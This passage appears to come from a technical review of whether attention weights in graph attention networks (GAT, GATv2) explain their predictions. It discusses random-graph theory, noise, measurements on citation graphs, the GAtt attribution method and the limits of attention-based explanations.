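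Brody and colleagues also added random false edges to two large graphs before training. Accuracy fell for both models, but less for GATv2. Brody and colleagues suggest that dynamic attention helps the network tell real edges from false ones. This is plausible, but the experiment measured accuracy, not the weights on the false edges.

GATv2 was more accurate than GAT on all of their benchmarks, but newer results are more mixed. *When Should Graph Attention Be Sparse?* (da Costa and Modenesi, 2026) compared seven models on eight datasets, and GAT had a better average rank (3.19) than GATv2 (4.06). But on Roman-Empire, a graph where neighbours rarely share a label, GATv2 was about 15 points more accurate. The static ranking therefore reduces accuracy substantially on some graphs and little or not at all on others.

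### Random graphs with two classes

Dynamic attention can favour the relevant neighbours only if the node features reveal which ones they are. *Graph Attention Retrospective* (Fountoulakis, Levi and colleagues, 2022) studies how clear the features must be, using a random graph model called the contextual stochastic block model. Each of $n$ nodes belongs to one of two classes with equal probability. Its features come from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ in one class and $-\mu$ in the other, and with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. Two nodes share an edge with probability $p$ if they belong to the same class and $q$ if they don't.

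Attention in this model is meant to separate edges within a class from edges between classes. How hard this is depends on the ratio $\kappa = \|\mu\|/\sigma$, which measures how clearly the features distinguish the classes.

In the easy regime, $\kappa$ grows faster than $\sqrt{\log n}$. Fountoulakis and colleagues construct a scoring function, of the same form as the GATv2 score in the table, that separates all same-class edges from different-class edges with probability approaching 1 as the graph grows. If $p \geq q$, each neighbour of the same class gets a weight of about $2/(np)$. A node has about $np/2$ such neighbours, so they share almost all the attention equally, and neighbours of the other class get almost none. The layer then classifies every node correctly.

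However, a linear classifier that uses only a node's own features also classifies every node correctly in this regime. The weights separate relevant neighbours from irrelevant ones most clearly when the neighbours aren't needed for the prediction, so a clear separation is weak evidence that the graph was necessary.

In the hard regime, $\kappa$ is at most of order $\sqrt{\log n}$. If $\kappa$ is below $\sqrt{2\log n}$, which is about 4 for a graph the size of Cora, no attention mechanism that uses only the two nodes' features can separate all the edges. At least a fraction $2(1-\Phi(\kappa))^2$ of the edges between classes look like edges within a class, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For $\kappa = 1$, this is 5%. The bound is loose, because checking whether both nodes fall on the same side of the midpoint between the classes would misjudge about 27%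 of these edges.

Another theorem covers the original GAT when $\kappa$ stays below a constant and the learned parameters are bounded. For nearly all nodes $i$, at least 90% of the neighbours in each class get a weight within a constant factor of $1/|\mathcal{N}_i|$, the weight that plain averaging would give, where $|\mathcal{N}_i|$ is the size of the neighbourhood. The scores contain little information about the classes here, so they behave like random noise.

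"Up to a constant factor" allows visible differences between weights. One neighbour can have three times the average weight and another a third of it without contradicting the theorem. If edges are drawn with thickness proportional to weight, the first edge would be nine times as thick as the second, yet the difference could come entirely from noise in the features.

Better weights would not always correct the prediction. Fountoulakis and colleagues also consider an ideal attention mechanism that uses a separate source of information to identify which edges join nodes of the same class. If the features are noisy enough, the layer still misclassifies some nodes even though its weights pick out exactly the right neighbours, because the average over those neighbours is too noisy.

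The theory is a limited guide to real GATs. Several of the results assume that nodes have at least about $\log^2 n$ neighbours. For a graph the size of Cora that would be around 60, but Cora's nodes have about four on average. Fountoulakis and colleagues expect similar results for sparser graphs but don't prove them. In their experiments they set the attention parameters by hand according to the theory, so the results show what attention can do but may not match what training produces. On Cora and three other citation graphs, they used the true labels to shift the classes closer together or further apart. The average weights were close to uniform when the classes were close, and favoured neighbours of the same class when they were far apart.

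Edge features can help the weights distinguish neighbours if they are clear enough. *On Classification Thresholds for Graph Attention with Edge Features* (2022) studies the same kind of graph with edge features added. Clear features led to large weights on edges within a class and tiny weights on edges between classes, while noisy features led to nearly uniform weights.

### Noise in the edges and noise in the features

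Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Graph Attention is Not Always Beneficial*, use the same random graph, with one feature per node and $p > q$, to ask when attention improves on plain averaging. They define two kinds of noise:

$$\text{structure noise} = \frac{p+q}{p-q}, \qquad \text{feature noise} = \frac{\sigma}{\mu}$$

Structure noise is high when a node has almost as many neighbours from the other class as from its own. The attention mechanism is deliberately simple and scores a pair of nodes $t$ if their features have the same sign and $-t$ if they don't, so $t = 0$ means plain averaging and a larger $t$ means stronger attention.

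When the features are clear, attention undoes the damage from bad edges. Suppose a node has three neighbours of its own class for every two of the other. Plain averaging shrinks the distance between the class means to $(3-2)/(3+2) = 0.2$ of its original size. With $t = 1$, the fraction is

$$\frac{3e - 2e^{-1}}{3e + 2e^{-1}} \approx 0.83$$

Attention does harm when features are noisy. If noise has given a node a feature with the wrong sign, attention gives more weight to neighbours with the same wrong sign, so averaging doesn't remove the node's error. The variance after one layer includes a term from plain averaging that shrinks as the number of neighbours grows, but attention adds a term proportional to $(e^t - e^{-t})^2$ that doesn't shrink. Ma and colleagues prove their results for high structure noise with low feature noise and for the reverse, but offer only comments and conjectures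 for the cases in between.

They tested the prediction on three citation networks (Cora, Citeseer and PubMed) by adding random noise to the node features. A trained GAT beat a GCN when there was little noise but fell behind as the noise increased. A network with a plain averaging layer followed by an attention layer was more robust to noise than the GAT. The averaging layer reduces the noise in the features, so the attention layer computes its weights from cleaner ones. This suggests that attention weights in later layers may sometimes be more trustworthy than those in the first, although they refer to representations that already mix several nodes.

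Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Gating and Learnable Temperature for Graph Attention Mechanisms* that noisy features can concentrate attention on unreliable neighbours instead of making the weights uniform. To correct this, they divide all scores in a layer by a learned number, the temperature, before the softmax. A high temperature brings the weights closer together. Their claim about noise is compatible with the theorem about near-uniform weights, which assumes bounded parameters and allows for constant factors. A GAT with noisy features can therefore have near-uniform weights or sharply unequal ones, and neither pattern identifies the relevant neighbours.

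### Measurements on real graphs

The first measurements came soon after the GAT paper. *A Regularized Attention Mechanism for Graph Attention Networks* (2018) compares the weights learned on Cora and Citeseer with equal weights and finds little difference for most nodes, including nodes with many neighbours.

Kim and Oh (2022), in *How to Find Your Friendly Neighborhood*, tested whether GATs attend to neighbours with the same label. For each node, they defined an ideal distribution that divides attention equally among the node itself and the neighbours that share its label. They measured how far the learned weights were from this ideal using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. On Cora, Citeseer and PubMed, the divergences for trained GAT weights looked similar to those for equal weights, and Kim and Oh concluded that the trained weights are close to uniform. The comparison alone doesn't prove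 this, since two different distributions can be equally far from a third, but the conclusion agrees with the direct measurements from 2018.

They also tested dot-product attention, which scores two nodes by taking the dot product of their transformed features. Its weights were concentrated on fewer neighbours than the GAT's, but in the last layer they matched the labels less well.

Near-uniform weights on these graphs are partly a result of the data. About 80% of the links in Cora and PubMed, and 74% in Citeseer, join papers with the same label. If all of a paper's neighbours share its label, equal weights are ideal by Kim and Oh's standard. A GAT trained on Cora has few irrelevant neighbours to learn from, so near-uniform weights there don't show that attention would stay near-uniform on a graph with more irrelevant neighbours.

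*Even Sparser Graph Transformers* (2024) found a similar pattern in transformers that attend along the edges of a graph. It measured the entropy of the attention weights, which is zero if one neighbour gets all the weight and highest if all neighbours get the same. On all four datasets, the weights were most even in the first layer and more concentrated in later ones. Without extra random edges, they were generally not very concentrated in any layer.

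da Costa and Modenesi provide some of the best evidence that attention scores can identify harmful edges. They replaced softmax with a function that can give some neighbours a weight of exactly zero, and let training decide how strongly to do so. On several datasets the function stayed at ordinary softmax. Where it moved away, it removed 42% of the attention weights. Restoring them in the trained network lowered accuracy by 7.1 points, and removing the same share at random cost 13.0 points more. Part of the loss from restoring them may come from running the network under conditions it hadn't been trained for, but the comparison with random removal shows that the scores had selected edges the network could do without.

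Knyazev, Taylor and Amer (2019), in *Understanding Attention and Generalization in Graph Neural Networks*, studied a different kind of attention, which weights the nodes of a graph when the network pools them into one representation. Their results don't apply directly to a GAT's edge weights, but they knew which nodes were relevant, which isn't known for citation graphs. In one task, the network counts the green nodes in a graph of red, green and blue nodes, so only the green ones should receive attention.

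In this task, attention learned from the counts alone had an average AUROC of 0.67 to 0.79 for picking out green nodes, depending on the model. Attention trained with the correct answers reached about 0.999. The difference came mainly from the random starting values. If the attention began by favouring the wrong nodes, the rest of the network adapted to them, and Knyazev and colleagues never saw a model recover. Two networks with the same design and data can therefore highlight different nodes.

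They also took models without attention, deleted each node in turn and measured how much the prediction changed. Ranking nodes by this change gave an AUROC of at least 0.99 in the counting task, much better than the learned attention. In a harder task, counting triangles, the advantage was small or absent. The AUROC was 0.77 to 0.79 for deletion and 0.63 to 0.77 for learned attention.

### What uniform weights leave out

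Near-uniform weights can be accurate, though people often take them as a failure of attention as an explanation. If a layer gives each of five nodes a weight of 0.2, it averages their messages, and a reader can correctly conclude that it weighted no neighbour above the others.

That still doesn't explain the prediction. Suppose a paper has four neighbours and a self-loop, all with a weight of 0.2, and that the score for the topic "genetics" is the average of the five messages. One neighbour sends 5 and all the others send 0, so the score is 1. Without that neighbour the score would be 0, and without any one of the others it would rise to 1.25. The weights are identical, but one neighbour is responsible for the entire score, and only its message shows this. (In a graph whose nodes all have the same features, a first layer's weights are uniform by necessity.)

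An easy way to test whether uniform weights describe the model well is to replace the learned weights with exactly equal ones and compare the predictions. If the predictions stay the same, the small differences between the learned weights had no effect on them, and a plot that exaggerates those differences through line thickness is misleading.

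## From a weight on an edge to its effect on one prediction

Users usually want to explain one prediction, but a GAT computes a single set of attention weights for the whole graph. In *GNNExplainer*, which introduced the post hoc method of that name, Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019) accept that these weights can indicate important structure. They object that an edge has the same weight whichever node's prediction the user asks about, even though in many applications an edge is essential for predicting one node's label and irrelevant to another's.

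The objection is correct about the raw weights. But combining the weights along each route to the target node can give the same edge a different score for each target, because a message that has crossed the edge passes through different weights on its way to different targets. The target node is the node whose prediction the user wants to explain.

### One edge, several weights

An edge also has a separate weight in every layer and head, and Ying and colleagues found it unclear which one to use. Cycles in the graph make the choice harder, because a direct neighbour of the target can also be a neighbour of a neighbour, so its messages arrive by several routes. Ying and colleagues averaged the weights over all layers and used the result as a baseline to compare with GNNExplainer. Later studies mostly did the same.

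By default, the `AttentionExplainer` tool scores each edge by its largest attention weight, taking the maximum first over heads and then over layers, according to PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.explain.algorithm.attention_explainer*. The target node determines which edges the tool keeps but does not affect their scores.

Averaging an edge's weights across layers includes weights that don't affect the prediction. In a two-layer GAT, the second layer's weights affect the target only on edges that lead into the target. On any other edge, the second-layer weight contributes to some other node's output, yet it still counts for half of the average. Taking the maximum across layers has the same flaw, and it also favours edges into nodes with few neighbours.

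### The computation tree

*Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* (Shin, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposes GAtt, a method for turning the weights into a score for one edge and one target. GAtt starts from the computation tree, which has the target as its root. Below the root are the target's neighbours and, because of the self-loop, the target itself. Below each of those are its own neighbours and itself, and so on for as many levels as the model has layers. Information flows from the leaves to the root.

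The same edge can appear in the tree several times. Shin and colleagues show this with a two-layer, single-head GAT trained on a synthetic graph to predict how far each node is from the nearest infected node. The target is node 27, which has three neighbours, including node 40. The edge from 40 to 27 appears once in the second layer, where it leads directly to the root, and again in the first layer, where it carries node 40's features into node 27's intermediate representation. That representation then reaches the root through node 27's self-loop.

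GAtt takes the weight of each occurrence, multiplies it by all the later weights on the way to the root, and adds up the results. In the example, the edge has a weight of 0.25 in the second layer and 0.9 in the first, and the self-loop has a weight of 0.25 in the second layer:

$$0.25 + 0.25 \times 0.9 = 0.475$$

The average over layers is (0.25 + 0.9)/2 = 0.575. The first-layer weight of 0.9 contributes only 0.225 in GAtt, because only a quarter of node 27's intermediate representation passes through the self-loop.

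The two numbers are on different scales, so the relevant comparison is how each method ranks the edge against others. Suppose the edge from node 70 to node 40 had a weight of 0.9 in both layers, and the edge from 40 to 27 kept its second-layer weight of 0.25. Averaging would give the edge from 70 to 40 a score of 0.9 and rank it first. GAtt would give it 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225 and rank it below the edge from 40 to 27.

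For a model with $L$ layers, let $\mathbf{A}(m)$ be the matrix of attention weights in layer $m$, with the weight on the edge from $i$ to $j$ in row $j$ and column $i$. The GAtt score of that edge for target $v$ is

$$\phi^{v}_{i,j} = \sum_{m=1}^{L} \big[\mathbf{A}(L)\,\mathbf{A}(L-1)\cdots\mathbf{A}(m+1)\big]_{v,j}\,\big[\mathbf{A}(m)\big]_{j,i}$$

The first factor is the sum, over all routes from $j$ to $v$, of the product of the weights on each route. For the last layer, $m = L$, there are no weights left to multiply, so the product is the identity matrix and only edges into the target contribute.

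The formula also describes a random walk that starts at the target and moves backwards along the edges for $L$ steps, with the attention weights as the probabilities of each step. An edge's GAtt score is the expected number of times the walk crosses it, so the scores of all edges, including self-loops, add up to $L$.

A small graph shows how this answers the objection about shared weights. Node A has neighbours B and C, which have no other neighbours. Every node has a self-loop, and all attention scores are equal in both layers, so every weight into A is 1/3 and every weight into B or C is 1/2. The table gives the score of the edge from C to A for each possible target.

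| Target | Second-layer occurrence | First-layer occurrence | GAtt | Average over layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 | 4/9 | 1/3 |
| B | none | 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| C | none | 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

The edge from A to C can't affect B's prediction, because no message that crosses it can reach B within two layers. GAtt gives it a score of 0 for target B. Its average weight is 1/2, the same as for the edge from A to B, so averaging would rank the two equally unless the software first removed edges whose messages can't reach the target.

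GAtt needs no training or random starting values, and using matrix products makes it fairly fast. For 10,000 target nodes in a large citation graph, Shin and colleagues report that GAtt took 924 seconds and GNNExplainer took more than eight hours. A simple gradient method took 232 seconds, so speed alone is not a reason to prefer attention.

### Several heads

For a model with several heads, Shin and colleagues average the heads in each layer before applying the formula. This treats every pairing of a head in one layer with a head in the next as equally important, although the network may rely on some heads much more than others.

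How well this works depends on the model's depth. In an experiment described below, Shin and colleagues measured how closely GAtt scores correlated with the effect of weakening each edge. As the number of heads rose from one to eight, the correlation stayed at about 0.85 in two-layer models on Cora, but in three-layer models it fell from 0.86 to 0.70 on Cora and from 0.85 to 0.60 on PubMed. They suggest that some of the extra heads are of little use. But when they used a single head per layer from a three-layer model with four heads, which head they picked made almost no difference to the correlation, which suggests that the heads had learned similar weights.

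El, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Mechanistic Interpretability of Graph Transformers via Attention Graphs*, combine weights similarly, averaging over heads and multiplying the matrices of successive layers. This gives a number for each pair of nodes instead of each edge. In their models, weights correlated less across layers than across heads, so they considered a simple average reasonable for heads but possibly insufficient for layers. Their product omits one route, because each layer also adds a node's previous representation to the aggregated messages, and this contribution doesn't appear in any attention matrix. A GAT without such a shortcut avoids the problem, because a node's own information passes through the self-loop, which has an attention weight.

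### The attention-reduction experiment

To test whether GAtt is faithful, Shin and colleagues weakened one edge at a time and ran the model again. They weakened each edge by setting its attention score to zero before the softmax, which they call attention reduction. They avoided deleting the edge because deletion can produce inputs unlike those the model saw in training, and they avoided setting its attention weight to zero because the weights would no longer sum to one.

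They used four citation graphs (Cora, Citeseer, PubMed and the much larger Arxiv) and three small graphs of university web pages (Cornell, Texas and Wisconsin), in which linked pages usually have different labels. On each graph they trained GAT and GATv2 models with two and three layers and a single head. They then picked 100 target nodes at random and weakened every edge that could affect each target. Three measures recorded the result:

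- the fall in the probability of the originally predicted class
- the rise in entropy, which is higher when the model spreads its probability more evenly over the classes
- whether the predicted class changed

For the first two, Shin and colleagues calculated the Pearson correlation between the size of the change and the edge's score. For the third, they used AUROC to measure how well the scores picked out the edges that changed the prediction. They compared GAtt with averaging over layers and with random scores. The table gives the correlation with the fall in probability for the two-layer models.

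| Dataset | GAT: GAtt | GAT: averaging | GATv2: GAtt | GATv2: averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Citeseer | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| PubMed | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Arxiv | 0.78 | 0.08 | 0.05 | −0.06 |
| Cornell | 0.81 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Texas | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.08 | −0.04 |
| Wisconsin | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

For GAT, the advantage over averaging is large on every dataset, and the results for entropy are similar. The correlations also stay high with three layers, where averaging does even worse on most graphs. Changing weight decay or dropout, two common ways to prevent overfitting, makes little difference on Cora.

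GAtt also did well at identifying the edges that changed a prediction. With two-layer GATs, its AUROC ranged from 0.87 to 0.99, compared with 0.68 to 0.92 for averaging. With two-layer GATv2 models, it ranged from 0.73 to nearly 1. Some of these figures are probably based on very few cases. Random scores should have an AUROC of about 0.5, but they had one of 0.13 for the two-layer GATv2 on PubMed, which is likely only if very few edges changed a prediction.

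The Pearson correlations need similar care, because a few edges with large scores and large effects can make them high. Spearman's rank correlation, which uses only the order of the edges, is less sensitive to those few. For the two-layer GAT on Arxiv, it was only 0.26, while the Pearson correlation was 0.78. GAtt seems to find the few edges with large effects there, but its ranking of the rest is not very informative.

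The method also extends to graph classification. Shin and colleagues summed each edge's scores over all target nodes, to match a GAT that sums all node representations before classifying the graph. In identifying edges that changed the prediction, the method had an AUROC of 0.87 on a dataset of molecules, compared with 0.47 for averaging. On a dataset of contacts between people in a hospital, the difference was small (0.60 versus 0.57).

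### How much comes from closeness to the target

GAtt differs from averaging in two ways. It sums an edge's occurrences in the tree, which favours edges near the target because they tend to appear more often, and it multiplies each occurrence by the later weights. Shin and colleagues used GATs to test two versions of GAtt, each with one part removed. One sums the occurrences without multiplying by later weights, and the other multiplies but takes the mean of the occurrences instead of their sum. The table again gives the correlation with the fall in probability.

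| Dataset | Layers | GAtt | Without later weights | Mean instead of sum | Averaging over layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.18 |
| Cora | 3 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| Citeseer | 2 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Citeseer | 3 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.21 |
| PubMed | 2 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| PubMed | 3 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.06 |

Both parts help in every case. The later weights matter more in deeper models, as expected, since those models have more and longer routes to the target.

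The version without later weights does surprisingly well in two-layer models, given how little it differs from averaging. An edge into the target appears in both layers of the tree, so it keeps both of its weights, while any other edge keeps only its first-layer weight. On Cora, this change alone raises the correlation from 0.18 to 0.77, so most of the improvement there comes from leaving out irrelevant weights and favouring edges into the target. A score based only on an edge's distance from the target might also do well. Shin and colleagues compared GAtt only with averaging and random scores in this experiment, so it is unclear how much the values of the attention weights improve on distance alone.

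### Setting a score to zero

Attention reduction changes the same weights that make up the GAtt score, so some agreement is built into the test. In a one-layer GAT, the GAtt score is the attention weight. If the attention scores are positive, an edge with a large weight has more weight to lose, so weakening it will tend to change the output more, even if the messages are unrelated to the weights. This can't explain the whole result, since averaging uses the same weights and has a correlation of only 0.18 on Cora. The experiment is therefore good evidence that GAtt combines a GAT's weights better than averaging does, but weaker evidence that the weights identify the edges on which a prediction depends.

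A more serious problem is that an attention score of zero has no special meaning. Adding the same number to every score in a neighbourhood leaves the weights and the prediction unchanged, but it changes the effect of setting one score to zero. The table shows this for a neighbourhood of three nodes with equal scores.

| All three scores | Weight of each node | Weight of one node after setting its score to 0 |
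|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| −2 | 0.33 | 0.79 |

The three neighbourhoods have identical attention weights, but "reducing" the attention lowers the weight in the first, leaves it unchanged in the second and more than doubles it in the third. The experiment is supposed to weaken the edge, but it strengthens an edge with a negative score.

The result can be misleading, as in the worked example from the start, where the output was 1. B, with a score of ln 2, added nothing to the output, and C, with a score of 0, supplied all of it. Setting B's score to zero makes the weights equal and raises the output to 4/3. C's score is already zero, so attention reduction measures no effect for C, although deleting C's edge would reduce the output to 0.

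Deleting the edge and letting the softmax redistribute the weights would avoid this problem, because the result doesn't depend on where zero lies. Deleting the edge is equivalent to setting its score to minus infinity. Shin and colleagues' worry about unfamiliar inputs seems less serious here than in some other settings, since a GAT is trained on neighbourhoods of many different sizes.

### The gap between GAT and GATv2

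GAtt's correlation on Cora is 0.85 for a two-layer GAT and 0.10 for a two-layer GATv2. The GATv2 was slightly more accurate, classifying 82.9% of the test papers correctly, compared with 82.0% for the GAT. On PubMed, the rank correlation for GATv2 is slightly negative. With three layers on Wisconsin, random scores had a slightly higher correlation with the fall in probability than GAtt did (0.04 compared with 0.03).

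Shin and colleagues attribute the gap to static attention. They argue that its fixed ranking of neighbours makes a GAT's weights behave more predictably than GATv2's. If they are right, GAtt works best with the attention mechanism least able to match neighbours to particular receiving nodes.

The choice of zero suggests another explanation. A GAT applies LeakyReLU last, which shrinks negative scores, so a score of −2 requires an input of −10. GATv2 applies it earlier, so it doesn't shrink the final score. Replacing a very negative score with zero could therefore greatly strengthen an edge that had a small weight and a low GAtt score. Attention reduction would then have a large effect on the prediction for some edges with low GAtt scores, which would weaken the correlation.

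Kim and Oh's model, SuperGAT, has two versions that help to compare these explanations. One uses dot-product attention and doesn't shrink negative scores. GAtt's correlation for the two-layer version on Cora was 0.17. The other multiplies the ordinary GAT score by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the dot product, so it shrinks negative scores even more than a GAT does. GAtt's correlation for this version was only 0.13. Large negative scores therefore can't be the whole explanation. Static attention fits better, since neither version has to rank nodes in the same order for every receiver, but Shin and colleagues did no experiment that isolates it.

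Whatever the cause, the results support only a narrower claim about the original GAT, not their broad conclusion that attention-based GNNs are "indeed highly explainable". GAtt also beat averaging for both GAT and GATv2 on synthetic graphs with planted answers, but those results measure agreement with the planted answers, not the effect of changing the model's attention.

### What the product of weights leaves out

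He, Rafiey and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, work out what a complete score would contain in a simple case. They consider a GNN that adds up its messages and has no nonlinear functions, and ask how much the edge from $i$ to $j$ in layer $m$ contributes to the output for target $v$. Let $x_i^{(m)}$ be node $i$'s representation after layer $m$, $\mathbf{W}^{(m)}$ the layer's learned matrix, and $\mathbf{g}_j^{(m)}$ the derivative of the output with respect to $x_j^{(m)}$. The contribution is then

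$$\mathbf{g}_j^{(m)}\,\mathbf{W}^{(m)}\,x_i^{(m-1)}$$

The first factor covers all routes from $j$ to the output, the second is the step across the edge, and the third is the information that enters the edge. In this linear case, the contributions of all edges in a layer sum to the output, and each contribution equals the change in the output from removing the edge in that layer alone.

The same reasoning applies to a GAT if one holds its attention weights fixed and leaves out its nonlinear functions. The contribution of an edge in layer $m$ is then

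$$\big[\mathbf{A}(L)\cdots\mathbf{A}(m+1)\big]_{v,j}\,\big[\mathbf{A}(m)\big]_{j,i}\;\mathbf{W}^{(L)}\cdots\mathbf{W}^{(m)}\,x_i^{(m-1)}$$

The attention weights here form exactly the term that GAtt uses for layer $m$. GAtt leaves out the rest, which is the message's content and what the learned matrices do to it, so it measures only how much of a message gets through.

In deeper models, GAtt also differs from edge deletion because it adds up the layers. In a three-layer GAT, information can travel from A to B, back to A and to B again, crossing the edge from A to B twice. GAtt counts this route once for each crossing, but deleting the edge removes it only once. As He and colleagues note, even a linear GNN can depend nonlinearly on an edge that has the same strength in every layer.

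Real GNNs also have nonlinear functions between layers. With ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, a message may have no effect because the next ReLU zeroes it out, and removing one edge can change which other messages affect the prediction. He and colleagues show that a ReLU network behaves like a linear one on average if every unit is active independently and with the same probability. This is a strong assumption, but in their experiments the linear model often approximated the effect of removing an edge in one layer well.

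A GAT has another nonlinearity, because messages in one layer help determine the attention weights in the next. C's first-layer message to A changes A's representation, which changes the second-layer score on the edge from A to B. The message can therefore affect the prediction for B by changing how much B attends to A. GAtt treats the second-layer weight as a fixed number, so it doesn't count this effect.

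## Why the weights miss the joint role of structure and features

Neither GAtt nor the raw attention weights account for what the messages contain. Ying and colleagues make this objection more broadly, writing that attention-based approaches either work only for specific architectures or "cannot explain predictions by jointly considering both graph structure and node feature information".

### The argument

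Ying and colleagues illustrate their goal for explanations with an imaginary social network in which a GNN predicts the sport each person will take up. If it predicts basketball for someone, the explanation should identify the friends who led to that prediction and the features that mattered, such as an interest in ball games. Edge scores could identify the friends, but a reader would have to guess which of their features mattered.

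Lin, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Neural Networks Including Sparse Interpretability*, repeat the objection to motivate GISST, a method that scores both edges and features. Neither paper spells out every step, but the argument seems to be:

1. A GNN's prediction depends on graph structure and node features.
2. An explanation should show which edges and which features mattered, and how they combined.
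3. Attention gives one number per edge (in each layer and head) and none per feature.
4. So attention weights are at best a partial explanation.

The first premise follows from how message passing works. The third is also a fact, and it is why Lin and colleagues left attention out when they compared methods for scoring features. The second is a judgement about what explanations are for, so it is the easiest to dispute.

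The conclusion is weaker than it may sound, since a partial explanation can be correct about what it covers. The second premise also requires both feature scores and an account of interactions, which occur when the effect of one input depends on another. A method can provide feature scores without accounting for interactions.

### The worked example again

In the worked example, B has the features (ln 2, 0) and a weight of 1/2, while C has the features (0, 4) and a weight of 1/4. The output of 1 comes entirely from C's second feature.

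If C's second feature changes from 4 to −4, the output changes from 1 to −1, but the attention weights stay the same because the scores use only the first feature. If C's second feature is $c$, the output is $c/4$, so these three weights are compatible with any output.

The example is extreme because one feature sets the scores and the other supplies the messages, but in a trained GAT a neighbour's message can also change while its score stays the same. C's part of the score is the dot product of its transformed features with $\mathbf{a}_2$, the half of the learned vector that multiplies the neighbour's features. Any change to the transformed features that is perpendicular to $\mathbf{a}_2$ changes the message but not the score. With eight heads, a change must meet eight such conditions to keep all the weights the same, but a great many changes to Cora's 1,433 word features can still meet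 them.

The messages also explain why deleting B's edge raised the output to 2 in the fidelity test, while deleting C's lowered it to 0. Let $o$ be the output, $\alpha_k$ the weight of neighbour $k$, and $m_k$ the number in its message that counts towards the output. If the softmax shares out $k$'s weight among the remaining nodes, the output changes by

$$\frac{\alpha_k}{1-\alpha_k}\,(o - m_k)$$

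For B this is 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, and for C it is 1/3 × (1 − 4) = −1. The weight scales the effect, but the sign depends on whether the neighbour's message is above or below the current output. Deleting a neighbour whose message equals the output has no effect, however large its weight.

*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* derives a similar expression for the gradient of a text classifier with one attention layer. The gradient for each word has two terms, both proportional to the word's attention weight. One comes from the word's own message, and the other from the word's influence on the attention weights. The second term contains the difference between the word's message and the weighted average of all messages. The shared factor helps explain why attention and gradients correlate to some extent in shallow models.

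Both terms appear in the example. A small increase in B's second feature raises the output at a rate of 1/2 because it adds to B's message, while a small increase in its first feature lowers the output at the same rate because it draws attention away from C. B's weight of 1/2 does not show either effect.

The example also contains an interaction. The table gives the output with and without the edge from C to A, for two values of C's second feature.

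| C's second feature | With the edge | Without the edge |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Deleting the edge lowers the output by 1, and so does setting the feature to zero. Doing both also lowers it by 1, rather than the 2 we would get by adding the effects, because neither the edge nor the feature contributes anything without the other. Crediting each with the full effect of its removal would therefore count the same output twice.

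### Identical features

In the example, different features can produce different outputs with the same weights. The converse case has identical features and different structures. Suppose that every node in a graph starts with the same features $h$. Then a GAT's attention weights are uniform within every neighbourhood, in every layer, and all nodes get the same output, whatever the edges. The proof has four steps:

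1. Every node has the same transformed features $\mathbf{W}h$, so every edge has the same score, $c = \text{LeakyReLU}(\mathbf{a}^{\top}[\mathbf{W}h \,\|\, \mathbf{W}h])$.
2. The softmax turns these scores into the weights $e^c / (|\mathcal{N}_i|\,e^c) = 1/|\mathcal{N}_i|$.
3. Node $i$'s new representation is $\sigma\big(\sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_i} \frac{1}{|\mathcal{N}_i|}\mathbf{W}h\big) = \sigma(\mathbf{W}h)$. The neighbourhood has dropped out, so every node gets the same result.
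4. The next layer again starts from identical features, so the same steps apply to it and to every later layer.

Using several heads makes no difference, because each head produces the same output for every node. The proof also covers GATv2 and dot-product attention, since it requires only that the scores depend on the two nodes' features and that the weights sum to one. The result may not hold for a GCN, because its fixed weights generally don't sum to one, so nodes with different numbers of neighbours can get different outputs.

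No edge affects any prediction in such a network, but a map of its attention would still show a pattern. The weights shrink as neighbourhoods grow, so if each edge were drawn with a thickness proportional to its weight, the thickest lines would be around nodes with few neighbours. Noisy features can also produce nearly uniform weights, but in that case deleting an edge can still change the output.

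In *Improving Attention Mechanism in Graph Neural Networks via Cardinality Preservation*, Zhang and Xie (2019) prove more generally that an attention layer can't distinguish two neighbourhoods if they contain the same features in the same proportions and the receiving nodes have the same features. For example, with self-loops, a red node with one blue neighbour gets the same output as a red node with one red and two blue neighbours, because both neighbourhoods are half red and half blue. Zhang and Xie also prove that these are the only pairs of neighbourhoods that no attention function can distinguish.

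In one test of the effect, the network had to predict whether a node belongs to a triangle. About 29% of the neighbourhoods in the data had the problematic property. An ordinary GAT was 78.4% accurate. Adding an unweighted sum of the messages, so that the number of neighbours affected the result, raised accuracy to 91.3%.

Plettenberg, Köhler and colleagues (2025) restate the limitation for GAT, GATv2 and graph transformers in *Flow-Attentional Graph Neural Networks*. It matters for electronic circuits, where several identical resistors are not equivalent to one. Giving each node a number or a random feature would distinguish the nodes, but the output would then depend on arbitrary labels, and the network would generalise less well. Plettenberg and colleagues instead normalise the scores over each node's outgoing edges. In the graph of A, B and C with identical features, A would then receive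 a total weight of 1/3 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 4/3 and B a total of 1/3 + 1/2 = 5/6, so their outputs could differ.

Another solution is to put structural information into the features. BA-Shapes, a synthetic dataset from Ying and colleagues, attaches small house-shaped groups of five nodes to a random graph. The network must predict whether a node is at the top, middle or bottom of a house, or outside the houses. The dataset has no node features, so Shin and colleagues gave each node its number of neighbours as a feature "to ease the training". Ignoring any edges to the rest of the graph, nodes at the top and bottom of a house both have two neighbours. But both of the top node's neighbours have three neighbours each, while only one of a bottom node's neighbours has three. A GAT with these features can use that difference to tell the nodes apart, and its attention weights then depend on structure because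 the features do.

### An edge that closes a cycle

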